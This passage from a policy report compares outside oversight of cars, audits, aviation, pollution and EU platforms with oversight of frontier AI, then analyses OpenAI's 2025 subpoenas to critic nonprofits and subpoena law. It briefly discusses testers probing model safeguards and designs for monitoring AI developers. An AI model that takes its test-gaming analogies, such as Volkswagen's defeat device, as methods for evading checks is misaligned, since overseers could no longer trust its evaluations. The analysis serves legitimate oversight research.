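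A company can also design a product to pass the test. In 2014, researchers at West Virginia University, funded by a nonprofit, measured the exhaust of three diesel cars on ordinary roads. One of them, a Volkswagen Jetta, emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen had installed software that detected the official laboratory test and turned up the pollution controls while it ran. The company disputed the findings for over a year and admitted cheating only after American regulators threatened to withhold approval for its new models. It later paid a criminal penalty of $2.8 billion.

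### Company finance

A company whose shares trade on an American exchange must publish accounts audited by an independent accounting firm, and anyone can read them for free. The company pays the auditor, but the auditor decides whether to approve the accounts. Executives who knowingly certify false accounts can go to prison.

Short sellers are a second check on companies. They borrow shares, sell them, and make money if they can buy them back for less. This gives them a reason to spend months looking for fraud, but also to exaggerate what they find.

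The German payments company Wirecard collapsed in June 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion of its reported cash probably didn't exist. The accounting firm EY had approved its accounts for about a decade. According to the Financial Times, EY relied for years on documents from Wirecard and a trustee instead of asking a Singapore bank directly whether it held the company's money. Short sellers and the newspaper's reporters, who had help from an insider, raised the alarm long before EY did.

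EY had the right to ask for better evidence but didn't use it. Germany's audit regulator later fined the firm €500,000 and barred it for two years from taking on new audits of listed companies and other businesses of public interest. After the energy company Enron collapsed, the US Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects and disciplines auditors.

### Aviation

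Taxpayers fund the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American plane crashes. It can enter crash sites, examine wreckage and subpoena records. The manufacturer usually helps, because it knows the aircraft best, but the board writes the analysis and decides what to publish.

The NTSB enforced this rule against Boeing in 2024. That January, a panel had blown out of an Alaska Airlines 737 in flight. Nobody died, but the board investigated and found that four bolts were missing. When Boeing gave journalists unpublished details of the investigation in June, the board cut off the company's access to investigative information and barred it from questioning witnesses at the hearing. In METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, by contrast, OpenAI decided which unpublished details the investigators could reveal.

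Investigators usually arrive after something has gone wrong, so aviation also has a system for catching problems earlier. Pilots, mechanics and others can report mistakes and hazards in confidence to NASA, which removes names and publishes many of the reports in a database. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates airlines, pays for the system but doesn't run it. The FAA generally waives penalties for pilots who report an accidental violation within ten days.

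Boeing's 737 MAX shows that a public warning may not prevent a disaster. Boeing had left a new flight-control system, MCAS, out of the pilots' manual. MCAS contributed to crashes that killed 189 people in October 2018 and 157 the following March. After the second crash, The Dallas Morning News found at least five complaints about the model in NASA's database. In one from November 2018, a captain called the manual "inadequate and almost criminally insufficient." Boeing settled with prosecutors for more than $2.5 billion in 2021 and admitted in the settlement that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS.

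### Industrial pollution

In 1984, a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Two years later, Congress required many American factories to report every year how much of each listed toxic chemical they release. The government publishes the figures by site in the Toxics Release Inventory, so residents can look up nearby plants. A company that fails to report correctly can be fined tens of thousands of dollars a day.

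Companies compile these figures themselves, often from estimates. But smoke and wastewater leave the site, so an outsider can sample them from a public road or riverbank without permission.

Canada has a similar register. To check it, scientists from Yale and the Canadian government flew over Alberta's oil sands and measured the carbon-containing gases and vapours in the air. In 2024 they reported that emissions exceeded the industry's figures by between 1,900% and more than 6,300%. The companies may have reported accurately under the rules, which left out many of the compounds that the scientists measured.

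### Social media

The European Union (EU) gives researchers a legal right to data from the largest online platforms. Article 40 of its Digital Services Act applies to platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, and it has separate rules for public and non-public data.

Public data includes posts and the number of people who liked them. Researchers apply to the platform itself, usually for access to an API, which lets software collect data in bulk. *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025), by the Irish media regulator Coimisiún na Meán, lists the conditions. Researchers must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and protect the data. They must also need the data to study "systemic risks", which include illegal content and harm to elections or children.

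Non-public data includes the results of a platform's tests of its own algorithms and records of what it showed to individual users, according to Alliancy's *DSA, EHDS*. Researchers have been able to apply for it only since October 2025. They must belong to a research institution and promise to publish their results free of charge (European Commission, 2025).

A national regulator decides whether an applicant qualifies. This is usually Ireland's regulator, because most of the big platforms have their EU base there. *Article 40(4) Of The Digital Services Act*, by the Irish law firm Matheson, describes the next steps. The regulator sends the platform a formal request for the data, the platform can ask for changes, and the two sides may go to mediation. The regulator can withdraw access later if the researcher no longer meets the conditions.

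X, Elon Musk's social network, has been the main test of the right to public data. In December 2025, the European Commission fined it €120 million, including €40 million for failures on researcher access, according to Stravato Emes (2026) in *Why Better Platform Data Won’t Show Regulators What They Need to See*. Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering (2026) report in *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data* that X had accepted only 4.7% of requests. Marsh and Seiling (2026) write in *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* that the access X offered was no better than any customer could buy for $5,000 or more a month.

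Researchers can also sue for data. In February 2026, a Berlin court ordered X to give the nonprofit Democracy Reporting International free use of its API until the end of June to study risks to Hungary's election. The group had lost an earlier case about German elections because it waited too long to go to court.

In July 2026, the Commission accepted X's promises to make its API free for eligible researchers and let them collect public data automatically. Pala (2026) reports in *EU Commission accepts X action plan to address bloc's digital rules breaches* that X must submit to an outside audit of these changes. But X is challenging the Commission's decision in court. Samuel (2026) warns in *X's Data Access Remedies* that the company may have made the promises only to avoid daily penalties, and that a successful appeal could change what researchers are entitled to.

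Not every platform behaves like X. An earlier post on the research blog Snurblog put TikTok's approval rate at about three quarters.

Regulators had received 49 applications under the right to non-public data by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). They had approved no applications by mid-September, according to notes on a conference talk by Bruns (2026), in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act*.

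One rejected application concerned Romania's 2024 presidential election, in which TikTok's systems for making money from content seemed to have helped some candidates unfairly. Three researchers at two Dutch universities asked for data including internal moderation guidelines and content that users had reported. They applied on 28 October 2025, the day the application website opened, and were rejected on 19 February, having failed five of the seven criteria. *If at first you don’t succeed* (Goanta and Iamnitchi, 2026) describes the team's mistakes. For example, the team couldn't prove its academic status because its documents weren't in an official language of the authority that decided the case. The paper recommends that researchers prepare as they would for a legal case, with help from their university's lawyers and security staff, which would be hard for a watchdog with a handful of employees.

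Even successful applicants have to trust data that the platform supplies. Stravato Emes cites studies in which research APIs left out about half of the content Instagram showed users on its Explore page and a quarter of the videos in TikTok's main feed. At a Paris event in November, a Commission official advised researchers to compare internal data with court documents, transparency reports and public records of advertisements, Alliancy reported.

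The Act also requires platforms to pay for an independent audit every year. Scott and Jahangir (2026) report in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* that an outside auditor rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running. So an auditor will sometimes give a failing rating to the company that pays it, though a bad rating doesn't guarantee that the company fixes the problem.

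A platform that breaks the Act can be fined up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover, according to Peers's *Digital Services Act* (2026). The maximum for giving regulators misleading information is 1%. In December 2026 the Commission asked the public for evidence on how well the Act works, and it aims to finish its evaluation by November 2027 (The Brussels Times, *EU seeks public input on key digital law amid mixed outcomes*, 2026).

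### How AI compares

| Field | What outsiders can get without the company's consent | Who pays | Who controls publication | What a company risks by misstating the facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer products | Anything on sale | Members, donors, sometimes governments | The tester | Fines or prosecution, if a regulator acts |
| Company finance | Accounts and audit reports of listed companies | The company pays the auditor; short sellers pay for their own research | The auditor decides its opinion; short sellers publish their own findings | Fines, investors' lawsuits, prison for executives |
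| Aviation | Investigators can get wreckage, records and testimony; the public can read their reports and pilots' anonymous warnings | Taxpayers | The investigator, or NASA for pilots' warnings | Fines or prosecution |
| Industrial pollution | Yearly emissions figures, and samples taken outside the site | The company pays for its reporting; outsiders pay for their own samples | The government, or whoever took the sample | Daily fines |
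| Social media (EU) | Public data, and non-public data if a regulator approves | Researchers' funders; platforms pay for audits | The researcher, within confidentiality rules | Fines of up to 1% of turnover for misleading regulators, or 6% for breaking the Act |
| Frontier AI | Products on sale, published documents, and whatever insiders or courts reveal | Mostly donors and volunteers, with free model access from companies | The watchdog, but the company can often cut unpublished information | Up to $1 million per violation in California, plus general consumer law |

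When an AI model is on sale, watchdogs can buy access and test it, much as consumer groups test products. Anyone can pay for ChatGPT and check whether it refuses to help with a cyberattack. But the model stays on the company's servers, so the company can see the tester's questions, change the model the next day, or close the account of someone who keeps trying to get around its safeguards. Brundage and colleagues recommend "safe harbors", legal protections for researchers who test models in good faith. Models whose weights a developer has published are easier to check, because a tester can download a copy and keep it, as Consumer Reports can keep a car seat.

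A watchdog that buys an AI product can't learn much from it about an unreleased model, how staff use AI inside the company, or why executives approved a release. No customer could have discovered the attack on Hugging Face by using ChatGPT, or found out why OpenAI's safety advisers decided that GPT-5.3-Codex didn't need extra safeguards. AI companies also don't give off anything comparable to factory smoke that outsiders could sample.

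Aviation offers the best model for investigating serious incidents. An AI investigator with the NTSB's powers could choose which records to examine, and it could publish its findings without the company's approval. It could also investigate near misses. The NTSB fully investigated the Alaska Airlines blowout although nobody died, whereas California's SB 53 didn't even require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack. Creating such an investigator would require legislation and staff who understand the models. This seems achievable, since the NTSB has long relied on manufacturers' experts without letting them write its conclusions.

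Confidential reporting would be easier to copy. A neutral body could take the incident reports that SB 53 keeps out of public records and publish them without names, as NASA does with pilots' reports. Disguising the source would be harder than in aviation, because there are thousands of airline captains and only a few frontier developers. An engineer who described an unusual failure might be easy to identify even if the report left out the company's name, so the body might have to combine several incidents or wait months before publishing.

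Compulsory audits should carry over too, and Illinois will require them from 2028, but Wirecard shows the risk of relying on them alone. Where possible, an auditor of an AI company should take test logs directly from the company's computers rather than accept a summary from its managers. Somebody should also check the auditors. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the American accounting board, that could revoke an auditor's accreditation.

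A public register would help with facts that companies can count, such as security incidents or the number of days outside testers had with a model before release. Every developer would have to answer the same questions in the same units, whereas each company now chooses what to include in its system card. The oil sands study shows the weakness of a register, which is that developers would have little reason to report a danger the form didn't mention.

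Short selling is the least useful practice for AI safety watchdogs to borrow. A short seller makes money when investors learn something that lowers the share price, and news of a skipped safety test may not lower it. Short selling also works badly against companies whose shares don't trade publicly, or against one as large as Google, where AI safety is only one of many things that affect the price.

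Article 40 is starting to cover AI directly. Peers notes that the Commission added ChatGPT to its list of very large search engines in August 2026. Bruns explains that the Act has no separate category for AI, and that ChatGPT qualified because it can now search the web. The Act's duties normally begin four months after a company receives notice, so researchers should soon be able to use Article 40 to request data on, for instance, how ChatGPT affects children in the EU. A campaign group like The Midas Project would have difficulty getting vetted for access to non-public data, because it isn't a research institution. Article 40 concerns the risks of services that people in the EU use, so it probably won't give anyone access to the records of a model that OpenAI runs only internally.

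### Secrecy

AI companies have a serious objection to a new right of access. Details of a model's dangerous abilities or a company's defences could help an attacker, and competitors would like to know how a rival trains its models. Such a right could therefore make the public less safe, or discourage companies from investing in research that others could copy.

Other industries also have secrets to protect, including dangerous ones. American chemical plants must tell the government how many people their worst possible accident could harm. Congress worried that terrorists would use this information to choose targets, so it restricted its publication online. Members of the public can read the details in federal reading rooms, for up to ten plants a month, and can take notes but not copies. A factory that wants to hide a chemical's identity in the Toxics Release Inventory must justify this to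 the government. The government still learns what the chemical is, and the public still learns how much of it the factory released.

The NTSB doesn't release cockpit recordings, but it can publish a transcript of the relevant parts. Financial auditors see confidential contracts and publish only their opinion of the accounts. Under Article 40, researchers may have to study sensitive data in a secure computing environment. HAKOM, Croatia's regulator, describes this option in *Verified Researchers and Data Access*. An official at the Paris event acknowledged that tighter security can stop researchers from using the tools they need.

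Companies sometimes exaggerate the danger of sharing data. According to Bruns's notes, platforms said researchers couldn't be trusted with sensitive data, while regularly selling the same data to customers. Meta, X and TikTok made a different complaint in Britain. They told the High Court that it would cost "millions of pounds" to collect the data demanded by Ofcom, the communications regulator. The judges ruled against them in October 2026, finding that they hadn't sufficiently explained why the demands were so onerous, according to LBC's *Social media giants must provide ‘vast’ amounts of data to Ofcom*. The data goes to a regulator with legal duties, so the ruling doesn't help private watchdogs get it.

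The security objection to disclosure is strong for model weights, instructions for making weapons and details of security systems, which few people should see even during an audit. It is much weaker for safety decisions, because a thief gains little from learning that a company's safety board met on a certain date or that an executive overruled it. A regulator or independent arbitrator with the unredacted documents could stop a company from hiding such decisions on security grounds.

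## OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics: the company's case and the critics' case

In August 2025, OpenAI's lawyers began demanding information from watchdogs as part of the lawsuit Elon Musk had brought against the company. The watchdogs had spent much of that year trying to get information from OpenAI.

### From Musk's lawsuit to the subpoenas

Musk filed his federal complaint on 5 August 2024 and added his own AI company, xAI, as a plaintiff that November, according to an order by the US District Court for the Northern District of California (2025). So a direct competitor was now suing to stop OpenAI from restructuring as a more conventional business. Local News Matters reported that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers scheduled the claim about OpenAI's charitable mission for autumn 2025 and put the others aside. She agreed that using the public's money to turn a nonprofit into a for-profit causes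 "significant and irreparable harm". OpenAI's nonprofit critics were making a similar argument.

In February 2025 Musk led a group that offered $97.4 billion for OpenAI. On 9 April OpenAI (2025) filed counterclaims accusing him of a "years-long harassment campaign" of lawsuits, social media posts and press statements meant to help xAI. On 12 August the judge refused to dismiss the harassment claim, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Loses Court Bid to Dismiss OpenAI's Harassment Claim* (2025). *Elon Musk tried to court Mark Zuckerberg* (Rogelberg, 2025) reports that OpenAI also told the court Musk had approached Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, about the bid. This explains why Meta appears in the subpoenas. TechCrunch's *OpenAI lawyers question Meta's role in Elon Musk's $97B takeover bid* reports that, by OpenAI's own account, neither Zuckerberg nor Meta signed the offer.

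On 19 August, a week after the judge's ruling, a process server (someone paid to deliver legal papers) knocked at Tyler Johnston's home in Oklahoma. Johnston, the founder and only employee of The Midas Project, was in California and heard about it from his roommate, Field reported in The Verge. He eventually received two 15-page subpoenas by email, one for the group and one for him.

A sheriff's deputy brought another subpoena to Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, as he and his wife sat down to dinner. Encode, which had three staff and had worked on SB 53, also received one. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, got one in August, and the institute got one on 2 October.

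By mid-October at least seven nonprofits had received subpoenas, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025). The other four were the San Francisco Foundation (a Bay Area grantmaker), the campaign group Ekō, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), and the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity (CANI). All seven had criticised OpenAI, most of them over its restructuring.

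### What OpenAI demanded

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, posted the company's list of nine requests for documents from Encode. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, a harsh critic of the subpoenas, transcribed the list in his newsletter (thezvi, *OpenAI #15*).

| | Documents OpenAI wanted from Encode | Limited to links with Musk, Meta or other named parties? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Musk's involvement in founding Encode | Yes |
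| 2 | Any part that Musk, Meta, Zuckerberg or the Future of Life Institute played in Encode's work concerning OpenAI or the lawsuit | Yes |
| 3 | Communications with the same people and organisations about OpenAI or the lawsuit | Yes |
| 4 | Actual or possible funding from Musk, direct or indirect | Yes |
| 5 | All of Encode's funders, with amounts and dates | No |
| 6 | Everything about OpenAI's governance or structure, and any possible change to it | No |
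| 7 | Everything about SB 53 or its possible effect on OpenAI | No |
| 8 | Musk's involvement in an open letter asking OpenAI about its restructuring | Yes |
| 9 | Everything about Musk's bid for OpenAI, or anyone else's | No |

Kwon invited people to read the list of requests and judge what it was about. Five of the nine are limited to Encode's links with particular people and organisations. The ninth has no such limit, but a group that had no part in any bid would have had little to hand over. Requests 5, 6 and 7 caused the trouble, because Encode would have had to search for and produce documents that had nothing to do with Musk.

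Request 6 covers emails to journalists and members of Congress about OpenAI's structure, though none of the nine requests mentions these people. A group campaigning against OpenAI's restructuring would have written such emails. Johnston received a similar demand, which he said amounted to asking for a list of every journalist, congressional office, partner organisation, former employee and member of the public his group had talked to about the restructuring.

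Johnston's subpoena didn't mention SB 53, but OpenAI asked him for documents about possible investments in the company. LASST reportedly had to produce its papers on two other California bills: SB 1047, an AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, and AB 501, which might have blocked OpenAI's conversion. OpenAI asked the San Francisco Foundation a few specific questions about Musk, Zuckerberg and Meta, and also requested everything the foundation had about OpenAI's structure and governance.

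### OpenAI's case

Musk, a rival, had sued to undo OpenAI's restructuring and, in OpenAI's view, was using every available means to damage the company. Evidence that he was also secretly paying nonprofits to campaign for the same result would help OpenAI's harassment claim, which the judge had just allowed to go ahead. OpenAI also had some reason not to rely on Musk's own files. According to an OpenAI filing quoted by Malay Mail (2025), when the company complained that Musk's side had produced no documents about the bid, his lawyers replied that the bidders had mostly talked in person or by phone.

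OpenAI had a more specific reason to subpoena Encode, which had filed an amicus brief (a document in which an outsider offers a court its views) supporting some of Musk's arguments. Kwon wrote that Encode had not fully disclosed its funding and that it was odd for a safety group to side with Musk. He called the subpoena a "routine step in litigation" and said that an organisation that gets involved in a lawsuit should expect questions about who is behind it. He added that if Encode had no relevant documents, it could say so.

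Kwon gave a similar reason for the other subpoenas. He said several organisations had campaigned against the restructuring after Musk sued, and OpenAI wanted to know who was funding them and whether they were working together. He described The Midas Project as one of several that were "suddenly newly formed". According to Landymore's *OpenAI Representatives Are Going to Critics' Houses With Threats and Demands*, Johnston answered that he had started it 19 months earlier. That would be around March 2024, five months before Musk's federal complaint. But Musk had filed a suit in a California court at the end of February 2024, which he later dropped, so Kwon was right that the group appeared at about the time the legal fight began.

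Ann O'Leary, a lawyer for OpenAI, argued more generally that critics should be open about their funding. She accused the groups of dodging questions about who funded them and wanted to know whether their backers held shares in OpenAI's competitors, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*.

OpenAI also had a reason to name the Future of Life Institute in the requests, since Musk had donated $10 million to the institute's research programme in 2015. The gift was a real connection between them, though it doesn't show who paid for the institute's work in 2025.

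Kwon defended the breadth of the requests as normal drafting, in which lawyers ask for "all" documents, the other side objects, and the two sides negotiate a smaller set. He thought critics had seized on one word and ignored hundreds of others that made OpenAI's interest in Musk clear.

He also gave an ordinary explanation for the deputy at Calvin's door: OpenAI's outside law firm had used its usual delivery company, and deputies often work part-time as process servers. Kwon had been told that someone phoned Calvin beforehand to arrange a time. Calvin told Field he was so surprised by the visit that he fist-bumped the deputy. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, but who delivered the demand doesn't affect whether OpenAI was entitled to the documents.

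### The critics' case

Encode was not a party to the lawsuit, but it had filed an amicus brief, as had Delaware's attorney general. Michael Page, a former litigator who had worked at OpenAI and later campaigned against the restructuring, wrote that nonprofits file such briefs all the time and that it is "HIGHLY unusual" to subpoena them for it. He added that Encode's brief already included information about its funding.

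Encode was involved in the case, but according to Page, The Midas Project, LASST and Ekō had filed nothing in it. All four had campaigned against the restructuring, through petitions, open letters or, in The Midas Project's case, *The OpenAI Files*. Page added that they had all publicly criticised Musk. Johnston had written that Musk ran xAI so badly that it made OpenAI look "saintly in comparison".

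The critics also objected that OpenAI could have learned most of what it said it wanted to know just by asking. Johnston said he would gladly have told the company he had no money from Musk, and that his group's tax filing showed it had brought in less than $75,000 the previous year. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation told Field that the foundation had met with OpenAI months earlier and said it had no relationship with Musk, financial or otherwise. If OpenAI doubted this, it could have demanded proof on that point alone.

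A full response would have taken the watchdogs time and, more seriously, shown OpenAI who had been talking about it and what they had said. The Midas Project had spoken in confidence to former OpenAI employees, and it held private information about some of the more than 10,000 people who had signed its open letter. Calvin said the requests covered his private messages with California legislators, college students and former OpenAI employees.

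OpenAI might also have learned from the subpoenas what its opponents planned to do next. The attorneys general of California and Delaware were still deciding whether to approve the restructuring, and the San Francisco Foundation was urging California's attorney general to insist on independent control of the nonprofit's assets. Bell called her subpoena a "fishing expedition" into the foundation's strategy. OpenAI completed the restructuring in late October, within weeks of serving the last known subpoena.

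SB 53 was still before the legislature or the governor when OpenAI demanded Calvin's documents about it. Kwon said OpenAI had not opposed the bill and had only commented on how to make it consistent with other rules. Calvin said the company had asked Governor Newsom to waive the bill's requirements for any developer that did evaluation work with the federal government. Kwon pointed out that OpenAI did such work, so the change would probably have exempted the company. OpenAI therefore had a lobbying interest in knowing how Encode was promoting the bill.

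James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Field that it was "really hard" to see why it would matter to the case whether Musk had funded the nonprofits, particularly when the evidence for a link was so speculative. He thought such requests might be appropriate between two giant companies but were oppressive when sent to nonprofits, which would face large legal bills whether they complied or fought. He suggested that OpenAI could have shown good faith by offering to pay those bills.

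Page, also a critic of OpenAI, disagrees with Grimmelmann about relevance. He accepts that the harassment counterclaim gave OpenAI a right to evidence from outsiders about Musk's conduct, as long as its requests were narrow and well-founded. This seems the better view, because secret payments from Musk to OpenAI's opponents would have been relevant to whether Musk was waging a campaign against the company. But a demand for everything Encode had on SB 53 is hard to reconcile with Page's conditions.

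### Dissent inside OpenAI

After Calvin described his subpoena, Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, criticised the subpoenas on X. He wrote that "this doesn't seem great" and that he might be risking his career by saying so.

Achiam agreed with his colleagues that Musk was "certainly out to get us", and he didn't accuse them of trying to silence anyone. But he thought there was enough public material to fight Musk with, and he worried that OpenAI would lose people's trust if it even seemed to be targeting "the little guy". He compared the episode to the 2024 dispute over OpenAI's non-disparagement agreements, a mistake that the company had admitted and corrected. Kwon, by contrast, defended the subpoenas a second time.

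Achiam's dissent is good evidence that a senior employee who sympathised with OpenAI's position in the lawsuit still thought the company had gone too far. It doesn't show why the lawyers wrote the requests as they did, and nothing in his posts suggests he was involved in the decision.

### What happened in court

The main court dispute in August was over what OpenAI could demand from Musk, his fellow bidders and Meta. Musk's lawyers argued that OpenAI's "expansive discovery" into the takeover bid was irrelevant to that phase of the case. OpenAI replied that its requests were targeted and covered "weeks, not years". It also wanted to question Musk and the other bidders under oath, because there were so few written records of their conversations.

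A judge had earlier allowed OpenAI to investigate the bid. In August the court, as quoted by Field, said it was reconsidering after seeing how much the company was "attempting to drive through this opening". Koenig (2025) reported on 29 August, in *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role*, that a federal magistrate judge, who handles matters such as discovery disputes, had blocked further discovery on the bid and on any involvement by Meta for the time being.

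Calvin later cited a magistrate judge's criticism of OpenAI's conduct in discovery. The criticism supports his complaint that the company was asking for too much, but the reported decision concerned the bid and Meta, so it doesn't establish that the court found the nonprofits' subpoenas improper. The Future of Life Institute still received a subpoena from OpenAI almost five weeks after the decision.

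The nonprofits mostly resisted. Encode found lawyers who worked for free and sent a written objection. Calvin says OpenAI never replied to it, but Kwon says the two sides' lawyers had civil exchanges, in which Encode's counsel said some of the documents didn't exist and refused to hand over others.

Johnston also found a lawyer, and as of October 2025 he had avoided producing everything OpenAI had asked for. The San Francisco Foundation called its subpoena "quite over-broad", and the Future of Life Institute called its own "quite broad". Less is publicly known about how Ekō, LASST and CANI responded.

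Press coverage mentions no ruling on any of the subpoenas to the seven groups and no attempt by OpenAI to have a court enforce one, though the court docket could contain an unreported instance of either. Kwon's statement in October also suggests that OpenAI had let the matter drop. He wrote that most of its questions to Encode remained unanswered, and added, "Discovery is now closed, and that's that."

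OpenAI treated Meta differently. When Meta objected to its subpoena in July, OpenAI asked the court to order it to produce the documents.

OpenAI kept pursuing its theory that Musk was organising attacks on it. In April 2026 Kwon wrote to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, accusing Musk of coordinating with Zuckerberg and asking for an investigation, according to Banker.bg's *OpenAI призова главния прокурор на Калифорния да разследва Мъск* (2026). The same week, OpenAI's lawyers told the Hollywood talent agency WME to preserve its communications about OpenAI and explain its work for Musk, according to Jones's *OpenAI goes after Ari Emanuel's WME in Musk legal drama* (2026). WME had begun sending out press releases for Musk's lawyer.

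### Which account fits the facts

OpenAI probably suspected that Musk was behind some of its critics. It was still looking for his allies in April 2026, long after the restructuring was complete and SB 53 was law. That month it wrote to WME, whose head, Ari Emanuel, had played a role in Musk's bid for OpenAI, according to Jones. If the company had only wanted to frighten small nonprofits, it would have had little reason to keep asking much more powerful organisations the same questions. The subpoenas also came soon after the ruling on the harassment claim.

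OpenAI's evidence against the nonprofits was weak, though. CANI's chair lived in a house owned by a company called Tesla Place, LLC, which made OpenAI suspect a connection to Musk, who runs Tesla. The couple who owned the house explained that the street used to be called Tesla Street. Kwon's two statements contain no evidence that Musk paid for or directed any of the campaigns. He relied on the groups' opposition to the restructuring, the timing, and gaps in what was known about their funding. Many people in AI safety opposed the restructuring for their own reasons, so a group's opposition was weak evidence that Musk was involved.

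The wording of the requests is the best evidence against OpenAI's account. In request 7, its lawyers asked for everything about SB 53, "including" anything that involved Musk, so his involvement was only an example of what they wanted. In request 8 of the same document, they asked only about Musk's involvement in the open letter, so they knew how to limit a request to him. Kwon may be right that they expected to negotiate. But Encode had to take the demand seriously as written, and if Calvin is right, OpenAI never replied to the objection that would normally start a negotiation.

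OpenAI asked Meta for similar material, so the demand for papers on the restructuring is easier to explain as standard drafting, and it is less likely that the lawyers invented it to burden small critics. Sending the same request to an organisation with one employee could still be unreasonable.

OpenAI's failure to enforce the subpoenas is harder to interpret. Critics could say that OpenAI never needed the documents and achieved its purpose by sending the demands. But litigants often abandon requests that turn out to be expensive or unpromising, and the August ruling may have discouraged OpenAI from asking the same court for help. The choice of recipients doesn't reveal OpenAI's motive either. The Tech Oversight Project, which co-published *The OpenAI Files*, had not reported receiving a subpoena by October 2025. OpenAI would presumably have included it whether the aim was to punish the report's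 publishers or to look for Musk's money.

Timothy Lee, a journalist who said he had covered such cases for 20 years, suggested that OpenAI might instead have hired habitually aggressive lawyers and failed to supervise them. This fits most of what is known, including the mixture of sensible and indefensible requests, even if nobody at OpenAI planned a campaign against critics. Lee didn't think this excused the company, and it doesn't explain why Kwon defended the requests after seeing the complaints instead of withdrawing the one about SB 53.

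The public evidence supports the critics' claim that the demands were broad and OpenAI's claim that it had a right to ask about Musk. It doesn't show that OpenAI meant to intimidate anyone. Messages between the company and its lawyers might show that, but they are normally privileged, so even a court may never see them.

### Who funds the watchdogs

OpenAI's question about funding would be fair even if the subpoenas were unfair. xAI stood to gain if a court or an attorney general blocked OpenAI's restructuring, so readers of a report urging that result would want to know whether xAI had paid for it. Watchdogs can hardly object to the question itself, since they ask whether evaluators take money from the companies they evaluate.

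Johnston's point about his group's tax filing is a good answer to the suggestion that a billionaire was bankrolling it. But American charities generally don't have to name their donors publicly, so OpenAI couldn't have learned from the filing who gave the $75,000. The dispute over Encode may have a similar explanation. Its brief could have disclosed some funding, as Page said, and still not have included the full list of donors Kwon wanted.

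There are good reasons for some of this privacy. A donor to an AI watchdog may work for an AI company, or hope to, and might stop giving if the company could get the donor list. Page also noted that nobody has a general legal right to know who funds their critics.

A subpoena is a poor way to achieve the transparency that O'Leary said she wanted, because the documents go to OpenAI's lawyers and the public may never see them. Readers of *The OpenAI Files* would not have learned about its funding from a donor list that only OpenAI could read.

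A watchdog could answer most of the legitimate question about who funds it by naming every donor above a certain amount and stating that it takes no money from AI companies, their owners or anyone acting for them. *The OpenAI Files* already includes a narrower version of this statement, covering OpenAI's competitors. Small donors could stay anonymous, since a $50 gift is unlikely to buy much influence. These disclosures wouldn't reveal a rival that hid a large donation behind another organisation, and the watchdog itself might not know where the money came from. A company with specific evidence of such a donation would have a good reason to serve a subpoena, and could limit it to that donation.

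## What a company can legally demand from a watchdog

OpenAI's lawyers didn't need a judge's permission to subpoena the company's critics. Rule 45 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets a lawyer for either side in a federal lawsuit issue a subpoena to anyone who may hold relevant evidence. The subpoena names the court and the case, and a judge can hold a recipient in contempt for ignoring it without a good excuse. But usually no judge reads it or considers whether it is fair unless someone takes the dispute to court.

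### From the demand to a decision

Under the rule reproduced in the Northern District of Illinois' *Rule 45. Subpoena*, a lawyer must send the other parties in the lawsuit a copy of a demand for documents before serving it. Any adult who isn't a party can then deliver the demand.

The recipient of a subpoena can object to producing documents by writing to the lawyer who sent it, within 14 days or by the date the documents are due, whichever comes first. The recipient then doesn't have to produce the disputed documents unless a judge orders it. Encode objected this way. To avoid testifying, the recipient would have to challenge the demand in court, because a written objection doesn't suffice.

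The sender can then negotiate, give up, or file a motion to compel, which asks a judge to order the recipient to comply. Instead of waiting for this, the recipient can file a motion to quash, which asks a judge to cancel or narrow the subpoena. The judge must do so if the subpoena allows too little time, demands privileged material, or imposes an undue burden.

These motions go to the court for the district where the documents must be delivered. The place of delivery must be within 100 miles of where the recipient lives, works or regularly does business. Tyler Johnston of The Midas Project lives in Oklahoma, so he would normally have fought his subpoena there rather than in California. The local court can transfer the dispute to the court hearing the lawsuit, but only if the recipient agrees or the circumstances are exceptional.

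The judge asks whether the evidence is relevant to a claim or defence and whether the demand is proportional to the needs of the case. Proportionality depends on how much is at stake, each side's resources, whether the sender can get the information elsewhere, and whether the likely benefit justifies the burden.

OpenAI has benefited from this test. In *X Corp. v. Apple Inc.* (N.D. Tex. 2026), two of Elon Musk's companies sued Apple and OpenAI over ChatGPT's place on the iPhone and demanded OpenAI's source code. The judge found the code irrelevant, and said he would have refused even if it had been relevant because the companies hadn't first tried to get what they needed without it. If a company demands everything a watchdog has on a California bill but says it only wants to know about Musk, the watchdog could make a similar argument. A judge may be less protective of a nonprofit's emails,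 though, because source code is an unusually valuable secret.

### Who pays

| Step | What happens | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Subpoena | A lawyer writes it and has it delivered | The sender |
| Objection | The recipient replies in writing | The recipient, unless a lawyer works for free |
| Negotiation | The two sides try to agree on a smaller set of documents | Usually each side pays its own lawyers |
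| Motion to compel or quash | A judge decides | Usually each side pays its own lawyers, but a judge can make the sender pay for an improper demand |
| Production | The recipient finds, reviews and hands over documents | The recipient at first, but the sender must cover significant expense if a judge ordered production over an objection |

In *Legal Voice v. Stormans Inc*, Judge Tashima (2013) explained how the last of these rules works for an advocacy group. A pharmacy and two individuals were challenging Washington State's rules on dispensing drugs, including emergency contraception. They subpoenaed Legal Voice, a women's rights group that had helped draft the rules, for 14 categories of documents. The trial judge allowed six, making the group produce what it had told government officials but not its internal discussions about what to tell them.

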